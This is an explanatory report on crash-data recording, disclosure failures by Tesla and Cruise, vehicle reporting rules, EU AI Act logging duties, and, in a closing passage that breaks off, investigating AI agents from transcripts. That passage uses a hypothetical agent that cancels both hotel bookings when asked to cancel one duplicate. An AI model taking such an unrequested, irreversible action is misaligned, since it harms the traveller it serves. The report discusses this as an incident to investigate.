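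In August the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). It is hard to know how much the snapshot influenced the verdict, because the jurors also heard how Tesla had promoted Autopilot.

The trial judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal was still pending in July. That month the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the $43 million in compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to $129 million and the total from $243 million to about $172 million.

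Tesla has since settled other Autopilot cases before they reached a jury. In September 2026 it settled one over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The terms are confidential, and the settlement means that no open trial will examine what the car recorded.

### Four ways to end up without the data

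An investigator who asks for crash data and gets nothing may be dealing with any of four failures, and each needs a different remedy.

| Failure | San Francisco | Key Largo |
|---|---|---|
| **Not recorded:** the car never stored the data | No. The car stored video and detailed logs | No. The car stored a snapshot |
| **Not kept:** the data existed, but a person or a program deleted it | No sign of this | The car marked its copy for deletion. What happened to Tesla's copy is disputed |
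| **Not disclosed:** the maker has the data but does not hand it over or reveal what it shows | Yes. Cruise left the dragging out of its first briefings and reports | Tesla said it could not find data that it had received |
| **Not readable:** outsiders have the data but cannot interpret it without the maker | Partly. Anyone could follow the video, but the logs needed Cruise's engineers | Yes. Police had the computer but could not get the snapshot from it |

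The Tempe crash is a real example of data that a car never recorded, because Volvo's braking system was off. In Key Largo, Tesla's statement that it could not find the snapshot was consistent with any of the first three failures, but the upload confirmation ruled out the first. Such a confirmation takes up almost no space, so regulators could require each car to keep a permanent list of its uploads, with the time, size and hash of each file. If the maker could not produce a listed file, investigators would at least know that it had existed.

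### Testing the remedies

A duty to preserve evidence would have mattered most in Key Largo. American courts already expect a company to keep relevant evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit, but the car marked its copy of the crash data for deletion within moments, before any lawyer could have intervened. The duty would have to apply to the car's design, for example by requiring the car to block deletion after a serious crash until an investigator releases the data. Such a duty would have changed little in San Francisco, where Cruise kept the video and logs.

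Sending an independent copy to a regulator or a trusted third party would have helped in both cases. The police in Florida could have requested the snapshot without relying on Tesla to find it. In San Francisco, the full video was ready more than nine hours before the DMV meeting, so officials could have watched it beforehand on their own computers. The copy has to be complete, though. The San Francisco police did receive a video, but it was only 14 seconds long and stopped too early.

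A less demanding version would have the maker deposit only a hash of each file. Investigators could then check that a file they received later was the original, and the hash would not reveal the file's contents. A hash would not have helped the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case, who needed the file itself.

Documenting data formats helps when outsiders hold data but cannot read it. If Tesla had published how its computers stored snapshots, a police laboratory could perhaps have done in 2019 what the hacker did later, although it would still have needed to copy the memory before anyone switched the computer on. In San Francisco, the video needed no special format and was enough to show that the car had dragged the pedestrian. To find out why, Exponent's engineers spent several days at Cruise going through the data frame by frame, studied the company's design documents and questioned its staff.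 With a list of data fields, they would have learned that the software had recorded a side impact, but probably not how it had arrived at that result.

Access to the car and its data helps investigators only if they have the expertise to use it. The Florida police had the right computer but asked a Tesla technician for help with it. The San Francisco police had the car and let it go. State regulators later rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist. The fullest public account of the San Francisco crash therefore comes from two firms that Cruise paid, and one of them, Exponent, says it could not guarantee the accuracy or completeness of the material Cruise supplied. Exponent's findings are still fairly credible because they identify errors in Cruise's own software and map.

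None of these measures would have made Cruise mention the dragging. NHTSA had the complete video within hours but still received two reports that omitted the most important fact. An agency that receives many crash videos may not watch each one closely enough to notice what the maker has left out, so it also needs an accurate description and a penalty for omissions. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a senior engineer or chief safety officer, as well as a lawyer, approve every crash report. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* has since changed how much detail companies must give about incidents.

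A complete copy of the crash data outside the company's control, together with an independent laboratory able to read it, would probably have been most useful in both crashes.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Crash recordings can reveal private information about people who never agreed to appear in them. Cruise's video showed a badly injured woman and the bystanders around her, and a private car's data can show where its owner goes. Concern for privacy seems to have partly motivated some of Cruise's decisions. A contractor who photographed the blood on the road said the company told him to bring in his phone instead of posting the pictures to the usual chat channel, and he believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. Cruise's chief executive wanted to show the media only four seconds of video, partly to avoid showing her injuries.

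These are good reasons to limit what the public can watch, but not to keep the facts from a safety regulator. Cruise could have told reporters that its car had moved again, without showing them any images. In Key Largo, the people with the strongest claim to privacy, the surviving victim and the family of the victim who died, were themselves asking for the data. A rule could also limit what investigators receive to the minutes around a serious crash, restrict who may view it, and require them to blur faces before publishing anything. Similarly, investigators can hear cockpit voice recordings in full, but the public generally cannot.

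The trade-secret objection is that detailed logs reveal how a company's software works, so competitors could copy it. Cruise said it redacted Exponent's report to protect confidential business information. The published version omits several pages on how the software interpreted the collision, and most of the rules it used to judge a collision's severity.

Even so, the report explains the mistaken side impact, the hidden pedestrian and the map error, so a company can evidently disclose the cause of a crash without publishing its design. Investigators can read the rest in confidence, and courts routinely order the parties in a lawsuit not to pass on commercial secrets. The objection is stronger against publishing full technical documentation. But some secrecy can reduce safety, because another developer might need the missing details to check whether its own cars could make the same mistake.

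Manufacturers can also benefit from giving investigators access. Cruise's video proved that the Nissan had hit the pedestrian first, although early news reports blamed the robotaxi alone. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the NTSB found in 2026 that a Tesla driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot before crashing into a house in Texas and killing a 76-year-old woman. Such a finding is more convincing from an independent investigator than from the manufacturer.

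## Recording and reporting rules for automated vehicles

The logs in the Uber, Cruise and Tesla cases existed because the companies had built their cars to keep them. The law usually requires much less. Depending on the country, it may require only a few seconds of speed and braking data, or a record of when control passed between the car and the driver. Some companies must also file a short report after a crash.

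### Event data recorders

An event data recorder continually replaces its old readings with new ones and saves the latest when the car crashes. It records speed, braking, throttle position and the state of the seat belts and airbags. US law does not require cars to have one. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2006) set standards for carmakers that choose to install them, and a safety group estimates that over 99% of vehicles now have one.

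Under the 2006 rule, the recorder keeps five seconds of data from before the crash, sampled twice a second. Later research for Congress found that these recordings often missed the critical manoeuvres at junctions and in crashes where a car left the road. In December 2024, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised the requirement to 20 seconds, sampled ten times a second, which increases the number of readings of each value from 10 to about 200.

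Makers originally had until September 2027 to comply. They objected that they would need more memory and larger capacitors, which supply power to save the data if the crash cuts the car's electricity. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a quarter of each maker's recorder-equipped vehicles must now comply from September 2028, half from 2029, three quarters from 2030 and all from 2031. Small makers have longer. NHTSA expects the delay to save the industry between $36 million and $90 million. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety had argued that makers needed only minor software changes and a little more memory. But the carmakers' trade association warned that the 2027 date might lead some companies to disable their recorders, which the law would allow.

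Some crashes may leave no record at all. The recorder saves its data if an airbag fires or the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. If a 2,000 kg car hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h and carries them along, the impact slows it by only about

50 × 70 / 2,070 ≈ 1.7 km/h.

In the Tempe crash, even a recorder that saved 20 seconds would have shown only a car travelling at a fairly steady 44 mph. These recorders do not record perception (what the software detected and how it classified each object) or planning (which actions it selected).

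### Who was driving

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. The car drives itself, but a driver must be ready to take over. The regulation requires a data storage system for automated driving, separate from the event data recorder, which keeps a list of events instead of continuous readings. The system adds an entry when someone switches the automation on or off, when the automation signals the driver to take over, and when the driver overrides the automation by steering, braking or accelerating. It also logs emergency manoeuvres and the triggering of the event data recorder. Each entry includes the time to the nearest second, and investigators must be able to tell which software version was running.

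This kind of memory helps when a driver and a manufacturer dispute whether the driver or the car was at fault. In comments on the US recorder rule, a group from the IEEE, an engineers' association, called it a "Scientific Witness" that distinguishes human from machine operation. The group urged NHTSA to adopt a standard for such a memory, but the agency went ahead with its delay without adding the requirement.

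The list leaves out most of what the software did between entries. It can show that the software requested help because of an unplanned event, but not that the software had misclassified a parked van as a road sign. It also doesn't record the other paths the software evaluated.

### What US companies must report

A regulator has to know about a crash before it can ask for any of these records. NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, currently requires 106 named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. It does not require private drivers or independent dealers to report.

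NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* distinguishes automated driving systems (ADS), which are meant to do all the driving within stated conditions, from Level 2 driver assistance. Level 2 systems steer and control speed, but the driver must pay attention throughout. The order applies if either kind of system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A company therefore cannot leave out a crash on the grounds that the system switched off just before impact.

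| Result of the crash | Level 2 | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report for this alone | Within five days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less | No report | By the 15th of the next month, if the ADS vehicle was the only one involved or struck something |

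The five days begin when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it has not verified the facts. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a late, incomplete or untruthful response can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

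That version took effect on 16 June 2025. It extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. The previous version had introduced the five-day deadline for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The 2025 amendment also added the $1,000 threshold and ended monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. Two companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information, and updates are due only when a company learns something new.

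The order runs until April 2028. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) announced that the agency would keep the order in its current form for now and was planning a permanent regulation. The notice also sought to reinstate the White House budget office's approval for collecting the reports. The previous three-year approval dated from March 2023. The approval matters because US law does not oblige anyone to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number.

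The reports contain much less than the companies' logs. They include the basic circumstances, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (ODD), and a written narrative. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the narrative, the ODD answer and the software version confidential. NHTSA has to request any sensor data in a follow-up investigation.

The agency also declined to require reports of near misses, because of the extra work for companies. The Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses in Austin hit nothing, so the order did not cover those incidents. Some commenters wanted independent checks on what companies report. NHTSA replied that such checks would delay the reports, and that it already compares the reports with police reports, news stories and complaints. That comparison can reveal a crash that a company failed to report, but it is less likely to reveal what the software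 did.

### Why the counts cannot rank companies

NHTSA expects about 3,700 initial reports a year on Level 2 systems and 5,400 on ADS. It publishes them every month, so anyone can count the reports from each company. Leaving aside duplicates, that number is roughly

R = λMd,

where λ is the number of reportable crashes per mile, M is the number of miles driven with the system on, and d is the share of those crashes that the company learns about. A safety ranking needs λ, but the published data give only R.

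Companies do not have to report their mileage. The share of crashes they learn about also varies widely, because some cars upload crash data almost immediately while others send little or nothing. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, so the maker may not hear about a crash unless the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on.

The effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking, as in this made-up example.

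| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system on | 400 million | 100 million |
| Reportable crashes per million miles | 1 | 2 |
| Reportable crashes | 400 | 200 |
| Share the company learns about | 95% | 30% |
| Reports | 380 | 60 |

Company A files more than six times as many reports, although Company B's cars crash twice as often per mile. Dividing by mileage would still wrongly rank A as worse, with 0.95 reports per million miles to B's 0.6. A fair comparison would also have to allow for road conditions, since driving a million miles on motorways is easier than in a city centre.

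Company A could make its record look better by collecting less data, because the order's definition of notice, though broad, covers only information that reaches the company.

NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and in 2026 it declined to add mileage reporting. This is reasonable for finding defects, because five similar narratives can justify an investigation even if nobody knows the crash rate. But without mileage, the public cannot work out which company's cars are safer.

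### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

A draft UN regulation, Regulation 185, would require much more from manufacturers before and after approval. The UN's forum for vehicle rules voted for it on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It is not yet in force. The UN notified governments of the draft on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months. The earliest possible adoption date is therefore the end of January 2027.

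The United States does not belong to that agreement, but it helped draft a parallel Global Technical Regulation. Each country must implement that regulation through its own rules, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Regulation 157 covers only automated lane keeping, while the new regulation covers automated driving systems in general, including fully driverless ones, in cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks. This is probably because, as with the runway model in the earlier sections, no list of tests can cover every situation the system will meet.

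A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The manufacturer's safety case has to show that the system is free of unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. For example, the manufacturer might claim that the car avoids people crossing away from a crosswalk, and support this with results from simulation, a test track and public roads. It would also need evidence that the simulator is realistic, because virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

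The safety management system is the company's set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life, and the regulation makes it subject to audit. Uber's self-driving division, which had no formal safety plan in 2018, would probably have failed such an audit. If a company's procedures are in order, an audit is less likely to catch a faulty assumption in its software.

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report critical and significant occurrences. These could include incidents without a collision, such as the school-bus cases, depending on how authorities interpret "critical" and "significant". Vehicles must also store data, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*.

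Negotiators changed the data recording specifications in June, shortly before the vote on the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The guidance for authorities on interpreting the regulation was still a draft in the autumn, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a vote on it for March. In October the European Commission proposed amendments, including an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Until the guidance is final, authorities could reasonably disagree about whether the same safety case is good enough.

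### Britain's inspectors

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for specialist inspectors whose main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of harm from automated vehicles. Their purpose does not include establishing blame or liability, which is similar to the rule for aviation investigations. The Act empowers them to investigate certain incidents and obtain evidence, so they could ask for the perception and planning logs that the other rules mostly leave with the manufacturer, provided the car had stored them.

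These powers do not appear to be in force yet. The Act marks the section on the inspectors' purpose as prospective. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*, the government brought most of the part on permits for automated passenger services into force on 15 May 2026, but not the chapter on investigations. The government's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, has a section on incident investigation, so the government was still working out how the system should operate. A robotaxi service could therefore start carrying passengers before the inspectors have the power to investigate it.

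### One crash, several records

Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway at 25 metres a second (90 km/h), and a van has broken down in its lane. Six seconds before impact, the car signals the driver to take over. The driver brakes 1.6 seconds before impact, but the car still hits the van and its airbags deploy. In this example, the car has both kinds of recorder and the American reporting order applies, a combination that no country currently requires.

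| Question | Event data recorder, old rule | Event data recorder, new rule | Regulation 157 memory | NHTSA report | Maker's detailed logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the driver brake? | To within half a second | To within a tenth of a second | To the nearest second | Only if the narrative covers it | Yes |
| How fast was the car going ten seconds before impact? | Not recorded | Yes | Not recorded | Only if the narrative covers it | Yes |
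| Was the automation on? | Not required | Not required | Yes | Yes, according to the company | Yes |
| When did it ask the driver to take over? | Not required | Not required | To the nearest second | Only if the narrative covers it | Yes |
| Did the software detect the van? | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Only if the narrative covers it | Yes |
| Have other makers' cars crashed like this? | No | No | No | Possibly, by comparing reports | No |

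The Regulation 157 memory shows that the automation was driving and gave the driver only a few seconds' notice. It has no entry for an emergency manoeuvre, so the car apparently never began one itself. With only the older recorder, investigators would see that the car held its speed until the last two seconds, and they might conclude that the driver had been inattentive.

A short calculation shows why that matters. If the driver braked at 7 metres per second squared, the car was about 31 metres from the van when braking began. It had covered 110 metres in the 4.4 seconds since the request, so it was about 141 metres away when it asked for help. From 25 metres a second, the same braking would have stopped it in

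25² / (2 × 7) ≈ 45 metres.

The car had plenty of room to stop by itself. Perhaps the software had detected the van but a planning rule made it wait for the driver, or perhaps it had not detected the van and requested help because the lane markings had faded. Engineers would correct the first fault by changing the rule. The second might require retraining the model with more images of stationary vehicles at dusk.

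The data in the recorders and the Regulation 157 memory would look the same in both cases. A company that knew which fault caused the crash could say so in the NHTSA narrative, but could also ask the agency to keep that part confidential. Under Regulation 185, the approval authority could check whether the safety case had covered stationary vehicles at dusk. Investigators would still need the detailed logs to identify the fault.

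## The EU AI Act: logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents

The EU's AI Act will require companies whose systems do high-risk work, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, to build logging into the system, keep the logs, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. They will have less choice than carmakers, who mostly decide for themselves what to put in their detailed logs.

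A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside assessment under one of the laws listed in Annex I. Most duties fall on the provider, which sells the system or puts it into service under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. If an employer buys a tool to screen job applicants, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

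### From a log entry to an incident report

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German engineering association, gives three purposes for the logs: revealing risks and major changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The Act specifies the logs' contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a wanted person's face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each session started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who checked the result. For any other system, the provider has to work out which events to record.

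Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. If the screening tool runs on the provider's servers, the employer may control very little of the log. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so years after a bad decision an authority might have a full description of the system but no record of what it did.

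Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime (SpringLex, *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers*, 2024). The purpose is to check whether the system still complies with the Act. This resembles EASA's continuous safety assessment, but Article 72 does not require the provider to set thresholds and evaluation periods in advance.

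Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority that polices products after sale. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The provider must report once it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within a fixed time of learning of the incident:

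- two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for anything else

The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule would prevent a company from quietly retraining a faulty model before anyone else could examine it. It protects the logs less clearly, because deleting old entries on schedule does not alter the system.

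The deadlines work best for harm that people notice, such as a patient's death. An unlawful pattern of rejections may go unnoticed for years. The reporting duty may also have gaps. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

### Which duties apply now

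In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed part of the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Annex III uses, such as recruitment and credit | Products such as medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Logging and retention (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | 2 August 2026, with the doubts below | 2 August 2026, with the doubts below |

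The National Law Review warns companies against treating the change as a broad pause. The amendment postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the logging and retention duties. Monitoring and incident reporting are in a later chapter, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* concludes that they have applied to product-linked systems since August 2026. That is a year earlier than the original Act provided, although the amendment was meant to give companies more time. On that reading, providers would have to report incidents involving systems that do not yet need to keep logs.

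Two other provisions suggest that the duties have little effect yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk until they apply. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to systems sold before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, that exempts all systems now on the market from both incident reporting and logging. Providers therefore have a respectable argument for waiting to report incidents, though a cautious provider would report them anyway.

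The same article creates a lasting gap in logging. If a company first sells a screening tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, it can still sell new copies in 2030 without the logs. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. Companies often retrain their models, so the size of this gap depends on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant change.

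The supporting guidance is late too. In September 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance for reporting serious incidents (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*), but it is unclear whether the Commission has finished it. The Commission was also supposed to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, which leaves providers of recruitment tools three months to use them before their obligations apply.

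### Turning Article 12 into log entries

Article 12 does not explain how to choose which events to log, so the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards that do. If the EU cites a finished standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. They can also comply in other ways.

The draft standard for logging is prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, published by CEN, the European Committee for Standardization. It defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen, so a recruiter's failure to review a rejected application could count. Other examples are changes in inputs, accuracy, data quality and security status.

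The provider must first use the hazardous situations it has identified to decide how much traceability the system needs. If the harm could be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take far longer than six months.

The table of contents of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, divides the events to be logged into those that help to analyse hazardous situations, those that indicate a substantial modification, and those that support monitoring by the provider or deployer. Separate clauses cover storage and retention, protection of the logs, privacy, and continual reassessment of which events to log.

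The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers the engineering of logs and is meant for use anywhere. CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft European edition, describes a typical log entry as a time, a source, an event code, the data and a severity level. The system's operation, human oversight, or automated monitoring for problems such as drift or unwanted bias can trigger an entry. The provider must justify its choice of events and the precision of its timestamps, and specify what the system does when the log's memory is full.

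According to VDE, logs must include error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. These entries record faults that software can detect. But a tool that wrongly rejects a qualified applicant may not trigger any error, so the provider also needs to record ordinary decisions.

Neither standard was final in mid-2026. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had reached the final-draft stage. The European one went out for comment on 28 May. CEN lists its publication date as May 2027, and that of the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 as June 2027. If both are published then, providers of recruitment tools will have about six months with the finished texts.

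### A recruitment tool that misreads parental leave

Suppose an employer receives 100 applications a month, half of them from women. A screening tool scores each one and passes those with at least 60 points to a recruiter. In March 2028 the provider updates the software that reads CVs, and the new version treats parental leave as unemployment. The pass rate stays at 30% for men but falls from 30% to 24% for women.

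A useful log for this tool might contain these entries.

| Event | What the entry records | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The tool reads a CV | Time, applicant code, software version, extracted fields | Parental leave recorded as unemployment |
| The tool produces a score | Score, pass mark, model version | Whether a replay gives the same score |
| Someone changes the software or the pass mark | Old and new versions or values, time, person responsible | When the problem could have started |
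| The tool receives an unsuitable input | Type of problem, such as an unsupported language | Use outside the intended purpose |
| A recruiter accepts or overrides the result | Decision, time, whether the recruiter opened the CV | Whether human review was real |
| Nobody reviews a rejection by the deadline | Applicant code, missed deadline | A safeguard that exists only on paper |

The fault costs about three women a month their chance of an interview, too few for the employer to notice by chance. Using the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power as in the sepsis example, the number of men and the number of women it needs to compare are each

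n = [(1.645√(2 × 0.27 × 0.73) + 0.842√(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.24 × 0.76)) / 0.06]² ≈ 676.

That takes more than 13 months of applications. Six months of logs would give the employer only about an even chance of detecting the difference, however carefully it analysed them. The provider could detect it much sooner by combining results from many employers, if the employers share them.

Suppose the employer notices the fault in May 2029, after 14 months, when it has affected about 42 women. If the employer deletes its logs after six months, the entries for about 24 of them are gone, along with every entry from before the update. Because the fault is still there, investigators can find the cause by taking a recent application, correcting the parental-leave field, running the tool again and seeing the score rise from, say, 54 to 66. But they can't identify everyone the fault harmed. If the provider had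 fixed the CV reader in October 2028, the remaining logs would contain no sign of the fault.

Errors in credit scoring take longer to appear. A borrower whom the model wrongly rated as safe might default 18 months after taking out the loan, and the bank can check the model only if it still has the original score and inputs. The Act partly allows for this by requiring financial institutions to keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, often for years.

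### How long the employer may keep the data

Log entries like these take up a few kilobytes per applicant, so the employer doesn't have the storage problem of an aircraft with a camera. The employer's main constraint is data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep data about identifiable people only as long as necessary for a stated purpose, and the AI Act leaves that rule in place.

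The employer can cite the Act's minimum retention period to justify keeping records for the first six months, but needs another reason to keep them longer. Possible legal claims are one reason, but they may not justify keeping records much longer. In Germany, for example, a rejected applicant normally has two months to claim compensation for discrimination. Keeping every CV for three years in case someone discovers a fault would be hard to defend.

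The employer has less intrusive options. After six months it could delete the names and CVs but keep the extracted fields, scores and software versions under a code, so that investigators could still replay the scoring. The GDPR would continue to apply as long as someone could link the code to a person, so the employer would have to explain why it needed the records and restrict access to them. The employer could also keep monthly counts of how many men and women passed, and could keep them indefinitely if the groups were large enough that the counts identified nobody. Investigators could see the disparity in the counts and use the coded records to help explain it.

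The clause on irreversible harm in CEN's draft could help justify longer retention, but the provider has to decide whether it applies. It arguably does here, because a lost job opportunity usually cannot be restored. The provider would then have to estimate how long the harm takes to surface. For this employer, 14 months plus some time for an investigation would be a sensible estimate, and 18 months would be a defensible limit.

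Testing for bias by ethnicity, religion or health is harder, because the GDPR gives such data special protection. The amended Act lets companies use it to find and correct bias if nothing less sensitive would work. They may not pass it to anyone else, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An employer could probably still send the provider overall pass rates for each ethnic group. But once the data is deleted, an outsider would struggle to check whether the correction had worked.

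The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, and receives the incident reports for those that are high-risk. It can order these companies to keep data and documents needed to assess compliance. If the screening tool were such a system, an order in May 2029 would save the remaining entries but could not recover those the employer had already deleted.

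### Aircraft, cars and machinery

Almost none of these duties apply directly to aircraft and road vehicles, which already need approval from specialised authorities. A second approval system for their AI could duplicate or contradict the first. The Act instead amends the laws for those sectors, so that the Commission must take certain requirements into account when it writes detailed rules about AI safety components.

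| Products | Does the Act apply directly? | What the sector rules must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Yes, though the Commission may remove overlaps | Their own existing requirements |
| Aircraft and road vehicles | Hardly at all | They must take Articles 8 to 15 into account |
| Machinery | Hardly at all, since the 2026 amendment | They must reflect Articles 8 to 15, quality management, log retention, monitoring and incident reporting |

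Articles 8 to 15 cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Whoever writes aviation and vehicle rules must therefore consider whether a system can log events, but the Act does not oblige them to consider how long logs must be kept or who must report an incident. For machinery, which the amendment moved to the sector route, the Commission must also cover log retention and incident reporting, in rules that apply by August 2028.

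The omission probably matters little in aviation, where a separate EU law already requires organisations to report many safety occurrences within 72 hours. EASA's guidance on recording also goes further than Article 12. Road vehicles depend more on the UN rules, which leave most perception and planning data with the manufacturer. "Take into account" is a weak instruction because the Commission could consider a logging requirement and decide that the existing recorders were enough.

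### Would the logs show the cause?

A provider could comply with Article 12 and still have logs that don't explain a failure. The article requires logs that help detect risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't require enough data to replay a decision. CEN's draft defines traceability in this context as being able to verify from the logs that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The recruitment tool would pass that test even though it misread applicants' CVs, because it was the approved version and was screening job applicants as intended.

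The usual reply is that a law covering everything from exam marking to medical devices cannot list the right log entries for each, so standards and sector rules must supply the detail. This argument has some merit. CEN's draft includes events for analysing hazardous situations, and ISO/IEC 24970 requires the provider to justify its choices. EASA asks for the inputs, outputs and crew interactions before an event, which a general law could hardly have specified.

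But both standards leave the choice of events largely to the provider's assessment of risk. The companion draft on risk, CEN's *AI Risk Management*, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't specify any levels. A provider that had never thought of parental leave would see no reason to log how its tool treated employment gaps. The introduction to ISO/IEC 24970 says that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. Continual reassessment would help with later failures, but the provider may not have the logs needed to explain the first one.

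The reply is also weakest for recruitment and credit. For these uses the provider normally assesses its own compliance, so no outside body checks before sale what the system will log. Banks have supervisors with their own rules on records, but recruitment has no body comparable to EASA. Rejected applicants often still have their CVs, which could replace one input missing from the logs.

Before sale, the provider could test whether a system's logs are complete enough to replay its decisions by giving an outside engineer the archived software and the logs of 50 randomly chosen decisions, and asking the engineer to reproduce the scores. Any mismatch would suggest that something was missing from the log. If all 50 scores matched, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that no more than about 6% of decisions were impossible to replay. The engineer would also need to change individual inputs,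 such as an employment gap, and see how the scores changed. The Act does not require such a test, but an employer could make it a condition of buying the tool.

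## AI agents in 2026: investigating incidents from transcripts

The recruitment tool makes one decision per applicant, and the record of it can fit in a few kilobytes. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, that works through a task in many steps with little human input. A single run can involve almost two thousand actions, and an early action may explain a much later one. Investigators work mainly from the transcript, a time-ordered log of the model's inputs and outputs.

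### What a transcript can contain

At each step the model reads the conversation so far and writes its next output. If the output is a request to use a tool, ordinary software called scaffolding runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act.

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel a duplicate hotel booking, and the agent cancels both bookings. A full record might contain these parts.

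| Part of the record | In the hotel example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The developer's standing instructions and the traveller's request | Whether the task was ambiguous |
| Model version and settings | The exact model and how much randomness it used | Whether an update introduced the fault |
| Messages | A question from the agent and the traveller's reply | Whether the traveller approved the second cancellation |
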